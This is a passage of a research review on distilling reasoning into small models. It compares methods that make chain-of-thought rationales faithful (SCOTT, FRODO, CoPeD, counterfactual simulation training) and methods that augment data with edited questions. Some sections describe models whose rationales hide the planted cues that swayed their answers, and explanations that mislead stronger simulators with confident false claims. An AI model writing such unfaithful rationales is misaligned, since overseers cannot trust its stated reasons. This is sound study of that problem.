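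The 2025 version of the study covers only CommonsenseQA. Hendriks and colleagues extended the comparison to e-SNLI and StrategyQA in the April 2026 journal version. StrategyQA is a good choice for checking the supposed contradiction because the counterfactual loss raised SCOTT's simulatability scores most on that dataset. The same students would still need a damage test, since rating more rationales can't show whether the students use them.

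Both papers also trained T5 students on fixed examples, whereas many newer models have learned to reason through reinforcement learning. *RFEval* compared versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B that share their architecture and, approximately, their pretraining data, and found that reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning less faithful. A student built on such a model may therefore start with a weaker link between rationale and answer than T5 had. Counterfactual training would then have more room to strengthen that link, but the T5 results would be weaker evidence of whether it would work.

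## Correcting faulty rationales and rewarding predictable ones

SCOTT's counterfactual loss trains a student to follow a faulty rationale to a wrong answer. FRODO kept this loss but used two models, one to write rationales and one to answer. Later methods instead train the student to repair the faulty rationale, or reward it for writing rationales that let a second model predict its behaviour.

### One model to write, another to answer

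In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) first measured how much existing language models use their rationales. For example, they took the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, changed Vulcan to Neptune, and obtained a rationale for each version. Then they gave a model the Vulcan question with the Neptune rationale. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the indirect effect. The drop for GPT-4 was 40 points on StrategyQA but only 21 on school maths, where GPT-4 tended to treat the altered steps as errors and continue correctly.

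Whether that should count against a model is debatable, and one of Paul and colleagues' examples is even more doubtful. The question, from StrategyQA, is whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York City without a rest. The distance is 7,670 km and the bird can cover at least 15,000 km, so the answer is yes. In the counterfactual rationale, the bird would need a rest *if* the distance were more than 15,000 km. Given this rationale, LLaMA-3-70B still answered yes. Paul and colleagues mark the answer as a failure, although the longer distance is only hypothetical.

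FRODO trains two small models. The writer first learns from rationales by GPT-3 and then goes through direct preference optimisation, with a correct rationale $r$ as the preferred text and a faulty one $r'$ as the rejected text. Some faulty rationales lead to a different answer and others are merely irrelevant. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(f(r) - f(r')\big), \qquad f(r) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(r\mid q)}{\pi_0(r\mid q)}$$

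where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi$ is the writer, $\pi_0$ is the writer before this stage and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the writer shifts probability from the faulty rationale to the correct one.

The other model reads the question with a rationale and answers. It learns to give the correct answer $a^*$ after a correct rationale and, as in SCOTT, the wrong answer after a counterfactual one. A third loss compares its raw score $h$ for the correct answer in the two cases:

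$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - [\,h(q, r, a^*) - h(q, r', a^*)\,]\big)$$

This reaches zero once the correct answer scores at least 1 higher after the correct rationale. (The paper prints a plus sign before the bracket, which must be a mistake because it would reward the opposite.) The answering model's losses contain no tags like SCOTT's, so the model can't satisfy those losses on a yes/no question without reading the rationale.

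The table shows accuracy in per cent for T5 students with 770 million parameters. QuaRel has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another, such as whether heavier or lighter soapbox cars go faster. OpenBookQA has four-option science questions.

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rationales | 63.6 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
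| FRODO | 68.4 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| Without preference training | 66.2 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 |
| Without the counterfactual loss | 65.2 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| Without the margin loss | 65.5 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 62.1 |

Removing the counterfactual loss lowers the average score by 3.1 points, more than removing either of the other parts. This is surprising, because the same kind of loss left SCOTT's accuracy roughly unchanged and appeared to hurt the small student in Hendriks and colleagues' comparison. The loss may do less harm in a model that only produces answers, but nobody has tested this by using the same loss in both designs.

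At 3 billion parameters, FRODO's lead on StrategyQA grows to 17 points (82.1% against 65.1%), but I don't trust the baseline. A student with ordinary training on OpenBookQA scored 67.6% on StrategyQA, higher than the student trained on StrategyQA itself. FRODO's gains on new data are smaller. For students trained on OpenBookQA, it raised the score from 67.6% to 69.4%. For students trained on QASC, it raised the score from 53.2% to 56.2%, which is not far above guessing.

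There is better evidence that the answering model came to depend more on rationales. Its indirect effect on StrategyQA was 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 after ordinary training and 34.6 without the counterfactual loss. On QuaRel the gain was only 2 points. The model that writes the rationales improved less. Paul and colleagues read 100 rationales and found that preference training had raised the share of relevant ones from 74% to 77% on QuaRel and from 54% to 59% on OpenBookQA.

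### Learning to repair a rationale

Correctness-perception distillation (CoPeD) removes the wrong answers from training. Xie, Yao and colleagues proposed it in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*. Their teacher, GPT-3.5, generates a correct and an erroneous rationale for each question, using prompts that lead to similar steps but different conclusions. A rationale counts as correct if the teacher's answer matches the dataset's.

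The student then has two tasks. In the first, it reads the question and writes the correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right", and the answer. In the second, it reads the question, the erroneous rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and writes the correct rationale. The two losses have equal weight.

Xie and colleagues argue that this breaks the link between question and answer, but neither loss does so directly. In the first task, the rationale always supports the right answer, so a student that answers directly from the question is not penalized. The second task does not involve an answer. If the student comes to use its rationales more, it is probably because the rationales have improved.

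A rationale can be bad even when the teacher's answer is right, so CoPeD also weights the examples in the first task. With $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$ for an example's losses on the rationale and the answer, its weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_a + |\mathcal{L}_r - \mathcal{L}_a|}{\tau}\right)$$

The last term in the numerator is the gap between the two losses, which is meant to measure how well the rationale and answer fit together. Adding this gap to the sum of the losses gives twice the larger loss, so the weight depends only on the larger one. At the usual setting of $\tau = 5$, an example whose larger loss is 0.5 counts 2.2 times as much as one whose larger loss is 2.5. This gives less weight to noisy rationales, but also to unfamiliar ones. It doesn't counter shortcuts, because they keep the answer loss low.

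The students trained on four-fifths of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy on the remaining fifth and average accuracy across four other test sets: further BIG-Bench tasks, exam questions from AGIEval, and the easy and hard halves of the ARC science questions. CasCoD is a rival method that splits learning into two steps, first the rationale and then the answer.

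| Training | LLaMA2-7B, BBH | LLaMA2-7B, other sets | Mistral-7B, BBH | Mistral-7B, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then answer | 58.5 | 40.7 | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| SCOTT | 43.1 | 28.7 | 31.9 | 38.2 |
| CasCoD | 60.2 | 47.3 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| CoPeD, repair task only | 63.1 | 49.1 | 74.4 | 56.2 |
| CoPeD, weighting only | 60.9 | 46.6 | 74.1 | 55.6 |
| CoPeD, both | 69.8 | 48.7 | 75.2 | 57.7 |

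CoPeD clearly beats ordinary training on rationales, including on new data. Its advantage over CasCoD is less certain, since CasCoD does better on test sets other than BBH when the student is Mistral. For LLaMA, adding the weighting to the repair task raised the score on BBH by 6.7 points and lowered it on the other sets by 0.4, so the weighting mostly helped on questions like the ones in training.

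SCOTT's results here look like a failed replication. On AGIEval, where every question has four or five options, the LLaMA student scored 12.8%, well below chance. A student that had only learned a shortcut should not score that low, but one whose answers were in an unusable form might. Otherwise, this would have been a useful test of SCOTT on new data.

To check the rationales, Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each one supported the student's own answer. The share that did rose from 74.2% with ordinary training to 81.2% with CoPeD. They call this faithfulness, but it measures consistency, because they didn't change any rationales to see whether the answers changed too. The check does catch some failures. After ordinary training, one student wrote that a dog leash was fuchsia but concluded that it was turquoise. The CoPeD student wrote the same rationale and concluded that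 it wasn't.

Another example from the paper shows that a consistency check can miss a wrong step in a rationale. In one puzzle, Michael is a liar and Leda says he lies. Delbert says Leda tells the truth, Tamika says Delbert tells the truth, and Fidel says Tamika lies. The question is whether Fidel tells the truth. The CoPeD student labeled Leda a liar, Delbert and Tamika truthful, and Fidel a liar, and answered no. The answer is right, but the label for Leda is wrong, because she tells the truth about Michael. The student seems to have given each speaker the label that the speaker gave someone else, which happens to produce the correct label for Fidel. The paper presents this rationale as better than the teacher's, which was correct at every step.

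In another experiment, the student had to write nothing, instead of the repaired rationale, when the input marked the rationale as wrong. Accuracy was well below that of the full method but still above that of ordinary training. Xie and colleagues take the drop as a sign that practising repairs improves the student's own rationales. It may, but the drop could also come from losing the extra practice at writing each correct rationale that the repair task provides. A better control would have the student write the correct rationale twice without seeing the faulty one.

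CoPeD's standard training never requires the student to judge a rationale, because the input indicates when one is wrong. Xie and colleagues also tried two versions in which the student had to judge its own rationales. When it found a fault, it rewrote the rationale and answered again in one version, and continued with the original in the other. Neither version performed noticeably better or worse than the standard one. The researchers conclude that the student can hardly verify its own rationales, which they attribute to its small size.

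The student was better at correcting faulty rationales when it didn't have to find them itself. When the experimenters sent back only the rationales behind wrong answers, it corrected 15–30% of those errors. That estimate is generous, because retrying only wrong answers can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Also, 8 of the 27 BBH tasks have only two options, so the student could correct an error on those just by switching its answer.

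### Rationales that predict behaviour

A reader of a rationale may want to know what the model would do if something in the question were different. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this into a training signal. Their method is not distillation from a larger teacher. An untrained copy of the model rewrites its rationales, and a second model, the simulator, only scores them. Each round of training has five steps:

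1. Make a pair of questions. Usually the original contains a planted cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer, and the altered version leaves it out.
2. Run the model on both.
3. Show the simulator the original question, the model's rationale and answer, and the altered question. The simulator predicts the model's answer to the altered question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the untrained copy rewrite the rationale, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
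5. Train the model to make the successful rationale $r^+$ more likely and the failed one $r^-$ less likely.

With $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the answers that go with the two rationales, the loss for a question $x$ is

$$-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x) \;-\; 0.4\,R\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big)$$

apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is larger when the rationale itself made the simulator's prediction right or wrong.

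One physics question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply stated that this was the answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would double and said the comment "seems wrong physically", but still answered "four times as much". A reader can now tell that the model would have answered correctly without the comment.

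Hase and Potts score the simulator on how often it detects that a cue changed the answer and how often it correctly identifies that a cue did not. The score is the geometric mean of the two rates, so a simulator that detects half of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms scores 71%. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. Training did not improve the score when the simulator was given only the answers, so the improvement came from the rationales. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by only one or two points.

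The method also worked on a student-sized model. On cues not seen in training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 35% to 61%, and the 235-billion-parameter version rose from 35% to 70%.

With rewriting, the model reached 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning alone, in which the model samples eight rationales per question and learns from their scores, took more than ten hours to reach the same level. The model trained with rewriting also scored higher on new cues (81% against 67%), and its rationales stayed about the same length, whereas reinforcement learning alone made them a third longer.

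The gains did not extend to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on these cues raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model fitted the training examples with opposing cues perfectly but still failed on new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is negation, which language models have long had trouble with.

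They also tried more general alterations, in which a language model inverted the question or changed its subject. With these, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on natural language inference and not at all on MMLU. On two other datasets it rose because the model's answers became more consistent, and the rationales added no further gain. Another experiment suggests why general alterations are harder. When the cue appeared only in the altered question, the model had to guess in advance which cue to discuss, and a rationale can't cover every change that someone might make later.

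Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) read the gap between 35 and 2 points, in *Would this change your answer?*, as a sign that results with planted cues may overstate what such training does in general. I think they are right, although the two figures are on different scales and the cue score started much lower. Their own training uses behaviour found in ordinary prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

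They trained two Qwen models to say whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The skill carried over to planted cues, which the training had not included. The same models were also trained to write free explanations. These explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often false. A reward from a weak simulator could therefore favour rationales that mislead stronger ones.

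### Predictable for the wrong reason

A rationale can also help a simulator without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a judge model a Wikipedia passage, a question about it, and another model's answer. The judge had to predict that model's answer to a second question on the same passage. Llama-3-8B's step-by-step rationales raised the judge's exact-match score by 24.0 points, but they also raised it by an average of 18.2 points when the judge predicted other models' answers. About three-quarters of the help apparently came from information about the passage that any competent model would use. Hase and Potts partly guard against this by keeping only those general questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer.

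The model can also become predictable by changing its behaviour. Hase and Potts found that too large a weight $R$ could make the model follow cues more often, because the rationales that earn the extra weight usually come with answers that a cue has changed. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its general statements about itself match what it does, and can train either the statements or the behaviour. Training the statements raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour cut failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

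If a model's behaviour shifts during training, labels collected at the start go out of date. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B and planted hints, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that the model learned to describe its current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed with that behaviour. At 60% or less, its explanations stopped matching its behaviour. Hase and Potts rerun the model before each round, which should help keep their labels current.

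### One faulty rationale under three objectives

Suppose a rationale for the albatross question is "New York is more than 15,000 km from Bucharest, so the bird would have to rest." The table shows what a student is trained to do under each objective.

| Objective | What the student reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Follow (SCOTT, FRODO's answering model) | The question and the faulty rationale | "No" |
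| Repair (CoPeD) | The question, the faulty rationale and a note that it is wrong | That the distance is 7,670 km, within the bird's range |
| Predict (Counterfactual Simulation Training) | The question, perhaps with a cue | A rationale that reveals how it would answer without the cue |

A student that follows rationales is as easy to mislead as to correct. CoPeD trains its student to correct the false distance, but only when it is given a note that something is wrong. When the student is answering, CoPeD has trained it to add "the rationale is right" and continue, even if it has just written the false distance itself.

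The third objective corrects or rewards the false distance depending on the student's behaviour. Suppose the prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is no. If the student would have answered yes without that opinion, the false distance misleads the simulator, and the rewritten rationale must attribute the student's answer to deference to the professor. If the student would have answered no anyway, the simulator predicts correctly and the false distance is rewarded.

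Only the repair objective depends on whether the distance is true, and even with that objective the student could memorise 7,670 km without learning to compare a distance with a range. Moving the destination to a city 17,000 km away would test this, because the stated range would no longer show that the bird could make the trip.

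## Adding edited questions to the training data of small models

A large model can also help train a small one by writing extra questions. The small model trains on them with the ordinary loss on the answer, as it would on questions from the original dataset. It is given no rationales or teacher probabilities, so any benefit must come from the new questions and their answers. Getting the right answer to each new question is the difficult part. Using wrong-answer rationales avoids this problem.

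### Choosing the answer before the question

Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, solve this by finding an answer first and then writing a question to fit it. They start from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. One search asks who is the captain of Richmond Football Club, and the answer is Trent Cotchin. A careless edit, such as asking who captained the club in 2050, would have no answer. Their method, retrieve-generate-filter, works as follows:

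1. A search-and-answer system called REALM looks up the question in Wikipedia and returns a ranked list of passages, each with a guess at the answer. The method throws away correct guesses and keeps the near misses, such as Jeff Hogg.
2. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters reads the passage with "Jeff Hogg" marked and writes questions that he answers, such as "Who captained the team in 1994?"
3. Six question-answering models try each new question. It survives if at least five of them give the intended answer.
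4. Among the survivors for each original, the method keeps the question that differs from it in the fewest words.

The filter in step 3 discards only about 5% of the questions and misses most of the errors. When the researchers checked 300 examples by hand, 29.8% were wrong before filtering and 25.3% after. In one incorrect example, the passage describes the actress Ruth McDevitt, who played "Mom Peepers" in a sitcom and later appeared in another series with Ann Sheridan. The question is who played the mother on the sitcom, and the answer is given as Ann Sheridan rather than McDevitt.

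### Letting a larger model write the question

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, kept the retrieval step but used general-purpose models of 6 to 20 billion parameters to write the questions and answers, expecting the questions to be more varied. The prompt contains the original passage, question and answer as an example, followed by a new passage. Four of the models write a question and answer in one step. The other two, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, write the question first and then answer it separately, with the option to reply "I don't know".

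Flan-UL2 then checks whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question. A question that fails this check can still enter the training data if at least two of three model runs agree with the proposed answer.

The new questions differ more from the originals than before. Retrieve-generate-filter turned "What was Beyoncé's first fragrance called?" into a question about the name of Rihanna's first. GPT-NeoxT, a chat version of the model that served as SCOTT's teacher, turned "What theater sits on Yale's campus?" into "Who founded the Yale Repertory Theatre?" The second edit keeps the topic but asks for a person instead of a theater, so it is hardly minimal.

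Sachdeva and colleagues trained the student, RoBERTa-base, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages, together with each set of additions. They used three random seeds and tested the student on six other datasets. The similarity scores in the table measure how close each new question is in meaning to its original, and two random SQuAD questions score 0.11. The gains are in percentage points over the student trained on SQuAD alone.

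| Question writer | Added examples | Similarity to original | Exact match, six-set average | F1, six-set average | Exact match, NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-generate-filter | 87,000 | 0.56 | +2.94 | +2.82 | +0.80 |
| Alpaca | 50,000 | 0.50 | +1.86 | +2.01 | +0.27 |
| LLaMA | 47,000 | 0.50 | +4.05 | +4.11 | +0.14 |
| GPT-JT | 45,000 | 0.48 | +3.61 | +3.60 | −0.09 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 44,000 | 0.45 | +4.20 | +4.24 | −0.22 |
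| Flan-T5 | 66,000 | 0.41 | +2.95 | +3.76 | +0.49 |
| Flan-UL2 | 71,000 | 0.41 | +4.08 | +4.42 | +0.78 |

Accuracy on SQuAD hardly changed. The largest gain on any dataset was 9 points, on TriviaQA's quiz questions after training with LLaMA's additions. On NewsQA, which uses CNN articles, no additions helped by more than a point. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that NewsQA requires combining several sentences, and that models prompted with simple SQuAD questions don't write questions of that kind.

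The test sets here are "out-of-domain" relative to the student's original training data, but the added questions may draw on the same sources as the tests. The question-writing model in retrieve-generate-filter was trained on Natural Questions, one of the six test sets, so the method's 4.3-point gain on that set doesn't show improvement on an unfamiliar source. Likewise, Sachdeva and colleagues attribute GPT-NeoxT's 5.3-point gain on biomedical questions to the medical papers in its pretraining data.

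### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A student that is often wrong on new data is less of a problem if its confidence falls when it is wrong. To test whether it does, Sachdeva and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 examples to predict from the student's confidence whether an answer was right. Averaged over the six datasets, the classifier was right 64.2% of the time for the student trained on SQuAD alone, 65.9% when edited questions from retrieve-generate-filter were added, and about 67.5% when the added questions came from LLaMA, GPT-NeoxT or Flan-UL2.

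The advantage disappears when the classifier also receives scores for how much different kinds of words influenced the answer. It then succeeds 71.3% of the time for the SQuAD-only student and between 70.2% and 71.6% for those three. When these scores can be computed, they help more than the added questions do.

Their other measure averages two errors: how far confidence falls below 1 on right answers, and how far it rises above 0 on wrong ones. A model that is equally confident in every answer scores exactly 0.5. When only confidence was used, the average across the six datasets improved from 0.51 to between 0.49 and 0.50. The added questions therefore made the student's confidence a somewhat better guide to which answers to doubt, but the confidence values are still very poor estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

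### GPT-3 as editor, a smaller model as filter

In CATfOOD, every student trained with added questions saw more data than the one without, and no student received the same amount of extra ordinary data for comparison. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for natural language inference, does include a student trained on fewer examples than its baseline. It uses GPT-3 to edit the premises of SNLI pairs. A parser splits each premise into phrases, and GPT-3 replaces one phrase at a time so that a chosen new label should apply. In the premise about the lady whose two children are eating a pizza, it might replace "eating a pizza" with "fast asleep", which contradicts the hypothesis that they are eating something.

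Simple rules then remove edits that copy the prompt or rely on negation words, the habit that caused trouble in human edits. After that, a DeBERTa model trained for the task acts as the filter. With $P$ and $P'$ for the old and new premise, $H$ for the hypothesis and $l'$ for the new label, it computes

$$\Delta = p(l'\mid P', H) - p(l'\mid P, H)$$

and keeps edits that raise the probability of the new label by a large margin. Chen, Gao and colleagues call DeBERTa the teacher, but its probabilities only select the data, and the student never learns to match them. In a human check of 510 examples, 83% of the edits had the intended label, about the same as for edits written by people.

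The student was RoBERTa-large. These figures are simple averages of its accuracies on seven robustness tests and three out-of-domain tests. WANLI is a collection of inference pairs that GPT-3 wrote from scratch and people labelled.

| Training set | Examples | Robustness | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| The same with human edits | 108,330 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
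| The same with DISCO | 165,418 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| WANLI | 102,885 | 72.4 | 77.8 |

Training on the 75,000 DISCO examples worked better than training on either 100,000 or 549,000 ordinary ones, so the amount of data can't explain the result. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from human edits when they compared equal amounts of data. One likely reason for the difference is that DISCO's edits repeat one another far less, scoring 0.23 on a common measure of overlap, against 0.79 for the human edits. Another is that DISCO edits SNLI pairs that models find ambiguous, and earlier work had found that training on ambiguous pairs makes models more robust even without edits. The baseline used random pairs, so some of the gain may come from the choice of pairs rather than the edits.

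The human edits also did well given how few there were. With an eighth as many added examples as DISCO, they improved scores on the robustness tests by 3.0 points, compared with DISCO's 5.1, but they produced almost no gain out of domain.

### Contrast or coverage

The usual argument for edited examples is that two nearly identical inputs with different answers should teach a model which detail determines the answer. But a generated question also adds a new passage, topic and wording. A student model could improve because its training data is more varied, even if the new questions were unrelated to the old ones.

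The Beyoncé example shows why contrast might be weak in this kind of data. Each question comes with its own passage, so a student that copies whatever perfume name it finds there can get both questions right. If a single passage described both singers' perfumes, the student would have to read the singer's name.

Sachdeva and colleagues say that more diverse additions go with larger gains, which would favour coverage, but their results support this only loosely. Across the seven question writers, the correlation between similarity to the original and average gain is −0.35 on exact match and −0.62 on F1, and with seven points neither is statistically significant. Questions from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, are about as similar to the originals as LLaMA's are, but they produce less than half the gain.

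Cleaner data could account for much of the difference in this comparison. In samples of 50 examples per source, one annotator found wrong answers in about 20% of those from retrieve-generate-filter and under 5% of those from LLaMA and Flan-UL2. Data quality also seemed to matter for text classification in *Macro (2026)*, where additions from one generator raised accuracy on both datasets, while those from a weaker generator lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

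Paranjape and colleagues ran the more useful comparison. They tested three ways of generating 90,000 questions to add to the 90,000 originals: from the original passages, from random Wikipedia passages unrelated to the original question, and by retrieve-generate-filter. The student was a T5 model that reads a passage. AQA consists of questions that people wrote to fool a model, and AmbigQA contains more precise versions of questions from Natural Questions. The table gives exact-match scores.

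| Added questions | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ | AQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 80.3 | 13.7 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 27.0 | 46.8 |
| On the original passages | 70.8 | 67.7 | 10.8 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 19.4 | 42.0 |
| On random passages | 71.1 | 74.3 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 32.6 | 23.3 | 42.5 |
| Retrieve-generate-filter | 70.2 | 79.9 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 28.9 | 46.8 |

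Over the six datasets other than Natural Questions, retrieve-generate-filter averages 6.0 F1 points more than adding the same number of questions on random passages. It averages only 2.2 points more than training without added questions, and most of that gain comes from the biomedical questions in BioASQ. Each figure comes from a single run, but the researchers estimate that scores vary by about half a point between runs, so the larger differences are real.

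Not all generated questions help the student, since the questions on the original passages and those on random passages both made it worse. Errors in the questions can't explain these results, because the questions on the original passages had the fewest (21%, against 25% for retrieve-generate-filter and 28% for random passages).

Contrast may not have produced the gain. New questions on the original passage should give the sharpest contrast, because the student sees the same text with two questions and two answers, but they did worst. For these passages, Paranjape and colleagues picked the new questions that differed most from the originals, because this worked significantly better than picking the most similar ones.

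The three sets also differ in where the answers come from. REALM's near misses are phrases that a search system selected as plausible answers to a real person's question. For the other two sets, a model picked likely answers from the passage without being given a question. The near misses may lead to more natural or harder questions, and either could help a student model whether or not the original question is in the training set.

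A student that is given only the question and must find the passage itself benefits more. Retrieve-generate-filter raised its average exact match on four other datasets from 23.8% to 27.5%, while training on questions about random passages left it at 23.9%. Because the input doesn't include the passage, the two inputs in a pair differ by only a few words, so the contrast is much closer to minimal. But this student also has more to learn from extra questions, because it must learn to search.

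### How close the new questions should be

Adding up to four new questions per original gave the student 360,000 additions instead of 90,000, but its scores stayed level or fell slightly. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that the errors and the generator's recurring patterns accumulate. If the gain comes from coverage, it soon runs out when one generator supplies all the questions.

They also tested closeness directly, adding the same number of questions each time. They measured pairwise consistency, which is how often a student that answers the original question correctly also answers the new one correctly. On new questions that differed from the original by one to four words, students scored 71.0% after training on equally close questions and 65.8% after training on questions more than ten words away. On distant test questions, the same two students scored 64.8% and 65.3%. Training on close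 questions therefore improved consistency on close test questions and lowered it only slightly on distant ones. This is the best evidence for contrast in these studies, although the test questions came from the same generator and nobody had removed the faulty ones.

Pairs from other sources show less. Training with retrieve-generate-filter raised consistency by 12 to 13 points on checked pairs from its own generator, but by only 1.2 to 4.2 points on three sets with questions that people wrote. (The text of the paper gives 5 to 7 points for those sets, which its table does not support.)

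Joshi and He found that training on one type of edit can hurt a model on other types. Paranjape and colleagues tested for this by separating edits that change *who or what* a question is about from edits that change *what it asks*. Training on either type improved consistency on both, and they conclude that the problem doesn't arise here. Their conclusion holds for generated pairs, but on AQA the student trained only on changes of subject fell from 63.2% to 58.8%, which looks much like the effect Joshi and He described.

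CATfOOD also hints at what training on close questions does. Sachdeva and colleagues hid the input words that mattered most to each answer and measured how far each student's confidence dropped. By most ways of ranking the words, it dropped furthest for the student trained on the retrieve-generate-filter set, which had the closest questions of the seven sets. That student's answers depended on more of the text, as one would expect of a model trained to tell similar questions apart. But GPT-NeoxT's student depended on the fewest words and had the highest average exact match, so depending on more of the text apparently did not produce the largest gains.

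### Comparisons of equal size

In a test with few training questions, Paranjape and colleagues replaced half of the real biomedical questions with generated ones and kept the total fixed.

| Training questions | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 42.9 | 23.7 |
| 500 real, 500 generated | 41.7 | 23.0 |
| 2,000 real | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 real, 1,000 generated | 44.6 | 26.8 |

Khashabi and colleagues found that yes/no questions generated by editing were roughly as useful for training as real ones. This makes generation attractive where experts are expensive, but it doesn't suggest that counterfactual questions teach a model something that ordinary ones cannot.

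Recent work has not settled the matter. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, keep the number of examples equal in question answering, but their student models also learn from the teacher's probabilities. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, report a 2.5-point gain for small models that grade other models' responses, but their pairs add training data, and they did not run a control with unpaired responses.

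A cleaner experiment would split a dataset at random into halves A and B and generate one new question from each original. One student would train on A plus the questions made from A, and another on A plus the questions made from B. Both would get the same number of examples from the same generator, with the same error rate. Any word that predicts the answer would be about equally common in the two halves, so the new questions would weaken that shortcut equally for both students. The students would differ only in whether their training set also contains the original of each new question. If the first student did better, closeness to a known question would matter in itself, whereas if the second did better, the benefit would come from the wider range of topics.

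## Matching the teacher on both sides of an edit

An edited example can come with the teacher's soft labels as well as a new answer. Comparing the soft labels for the original and edited versions shows how much the edit changed the teacher's predictions. Hamman and colleagues used such pairs in counterfactual-explanation-infused distillation (CoD), a method for training a student on very few examples. Kehelella and Dutta extended the idea from classifying sentences to answering questions from a passage. Both methods raised scores, but the theory assumes that the kind of error a shortcut causes does not occur, and the question-answering experiments use a weak baseline. A student that copies its teacher closely can also copy the teacher's shortcuts.

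### Editing until the prediction flips

CoD needs a teacher that already does the task well and a small set of labelled sentences. Each sentence goes through three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the sentence and its label and makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, as when "I loved the movie" becomes "I hated the movie".
2. The teacher classifies the edited sentence. The edit counts as a counterfactual only if the teacher's prediction flips.
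3. The student trains on both versions in the same batch. The edited version has the reversed label and its own soft labels from the teacher.

Hamman and colleagues use the standard loss and set $\alpha$, the weight on the KL term, to 20, so the student mostly learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

They illustrate the idea with points on a plane that form two interlocking half-moons. Many boundaries can separate a few scattered points. A pair of points on either side of the teacher's boundary constrains the student's boundary much more, because it has to pass between them. A student trained on 20 random points drew a boundary quite unlike the teacher's. Another, trained on 10 points and their 10 counterfactuals, followed the teacher's boundary more closely.

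Hamman and colleagues also give a statistical argument based on logistic regression. The information an example carries about the model's weights scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability for one of the two classes. This product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$, so an example on the boundary carries about five times as much information as one at $p = 0.95$.

This argument probably doesn't explain CoD's results. The proof places the counterfactuals on the boundary, but a teacher that gives "I loved the movie" a probability near 1 of being positive is likely to give "I hated the movie" a probability near 0, so both are far from 0.5. The proof also concerns ordinary labels, which are noisy, whereas a logistic student that gets the teacher's exact probabilities can recover the teacher's weights from any sufficiently varied examples, whether or not they are near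 the boundary.

### How far apart the boundaries can be

A geometric argument covers non-linear models and allows counterfactuals that lie some way past the boundary. It treats each text as a point in the space of the model's input vectors. Let $d$ be the greatest distance between an original and its edited version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the coverage gap, which is explained below. The proof takes one pair at a time:

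1. The teacher predicts different classes for the two versions. On the straight line between them, its probability must therefore pass through 0.5 at some point $t$.
2. The student agrees with the teacher on both versions, so its probability also passes through 0.5 on that line, at some point $s$.
3. The line is at most $d$ long, so $t$ and $s$ are at most $d$ apart.
4. Suppose every point on the teacher's boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of one of the crossings $t$. Then every such point is within $d + \varepsilon$ of the student's boundary.
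5. Suppose every point on the student's boundary is likewise within $\varepsilon$ of one of the crossings $s$. Then every such point is within $d + \varepsilon$ of the teacher's boundary.

Together, the last two steps give

$$H \le d + \varepsilon$$

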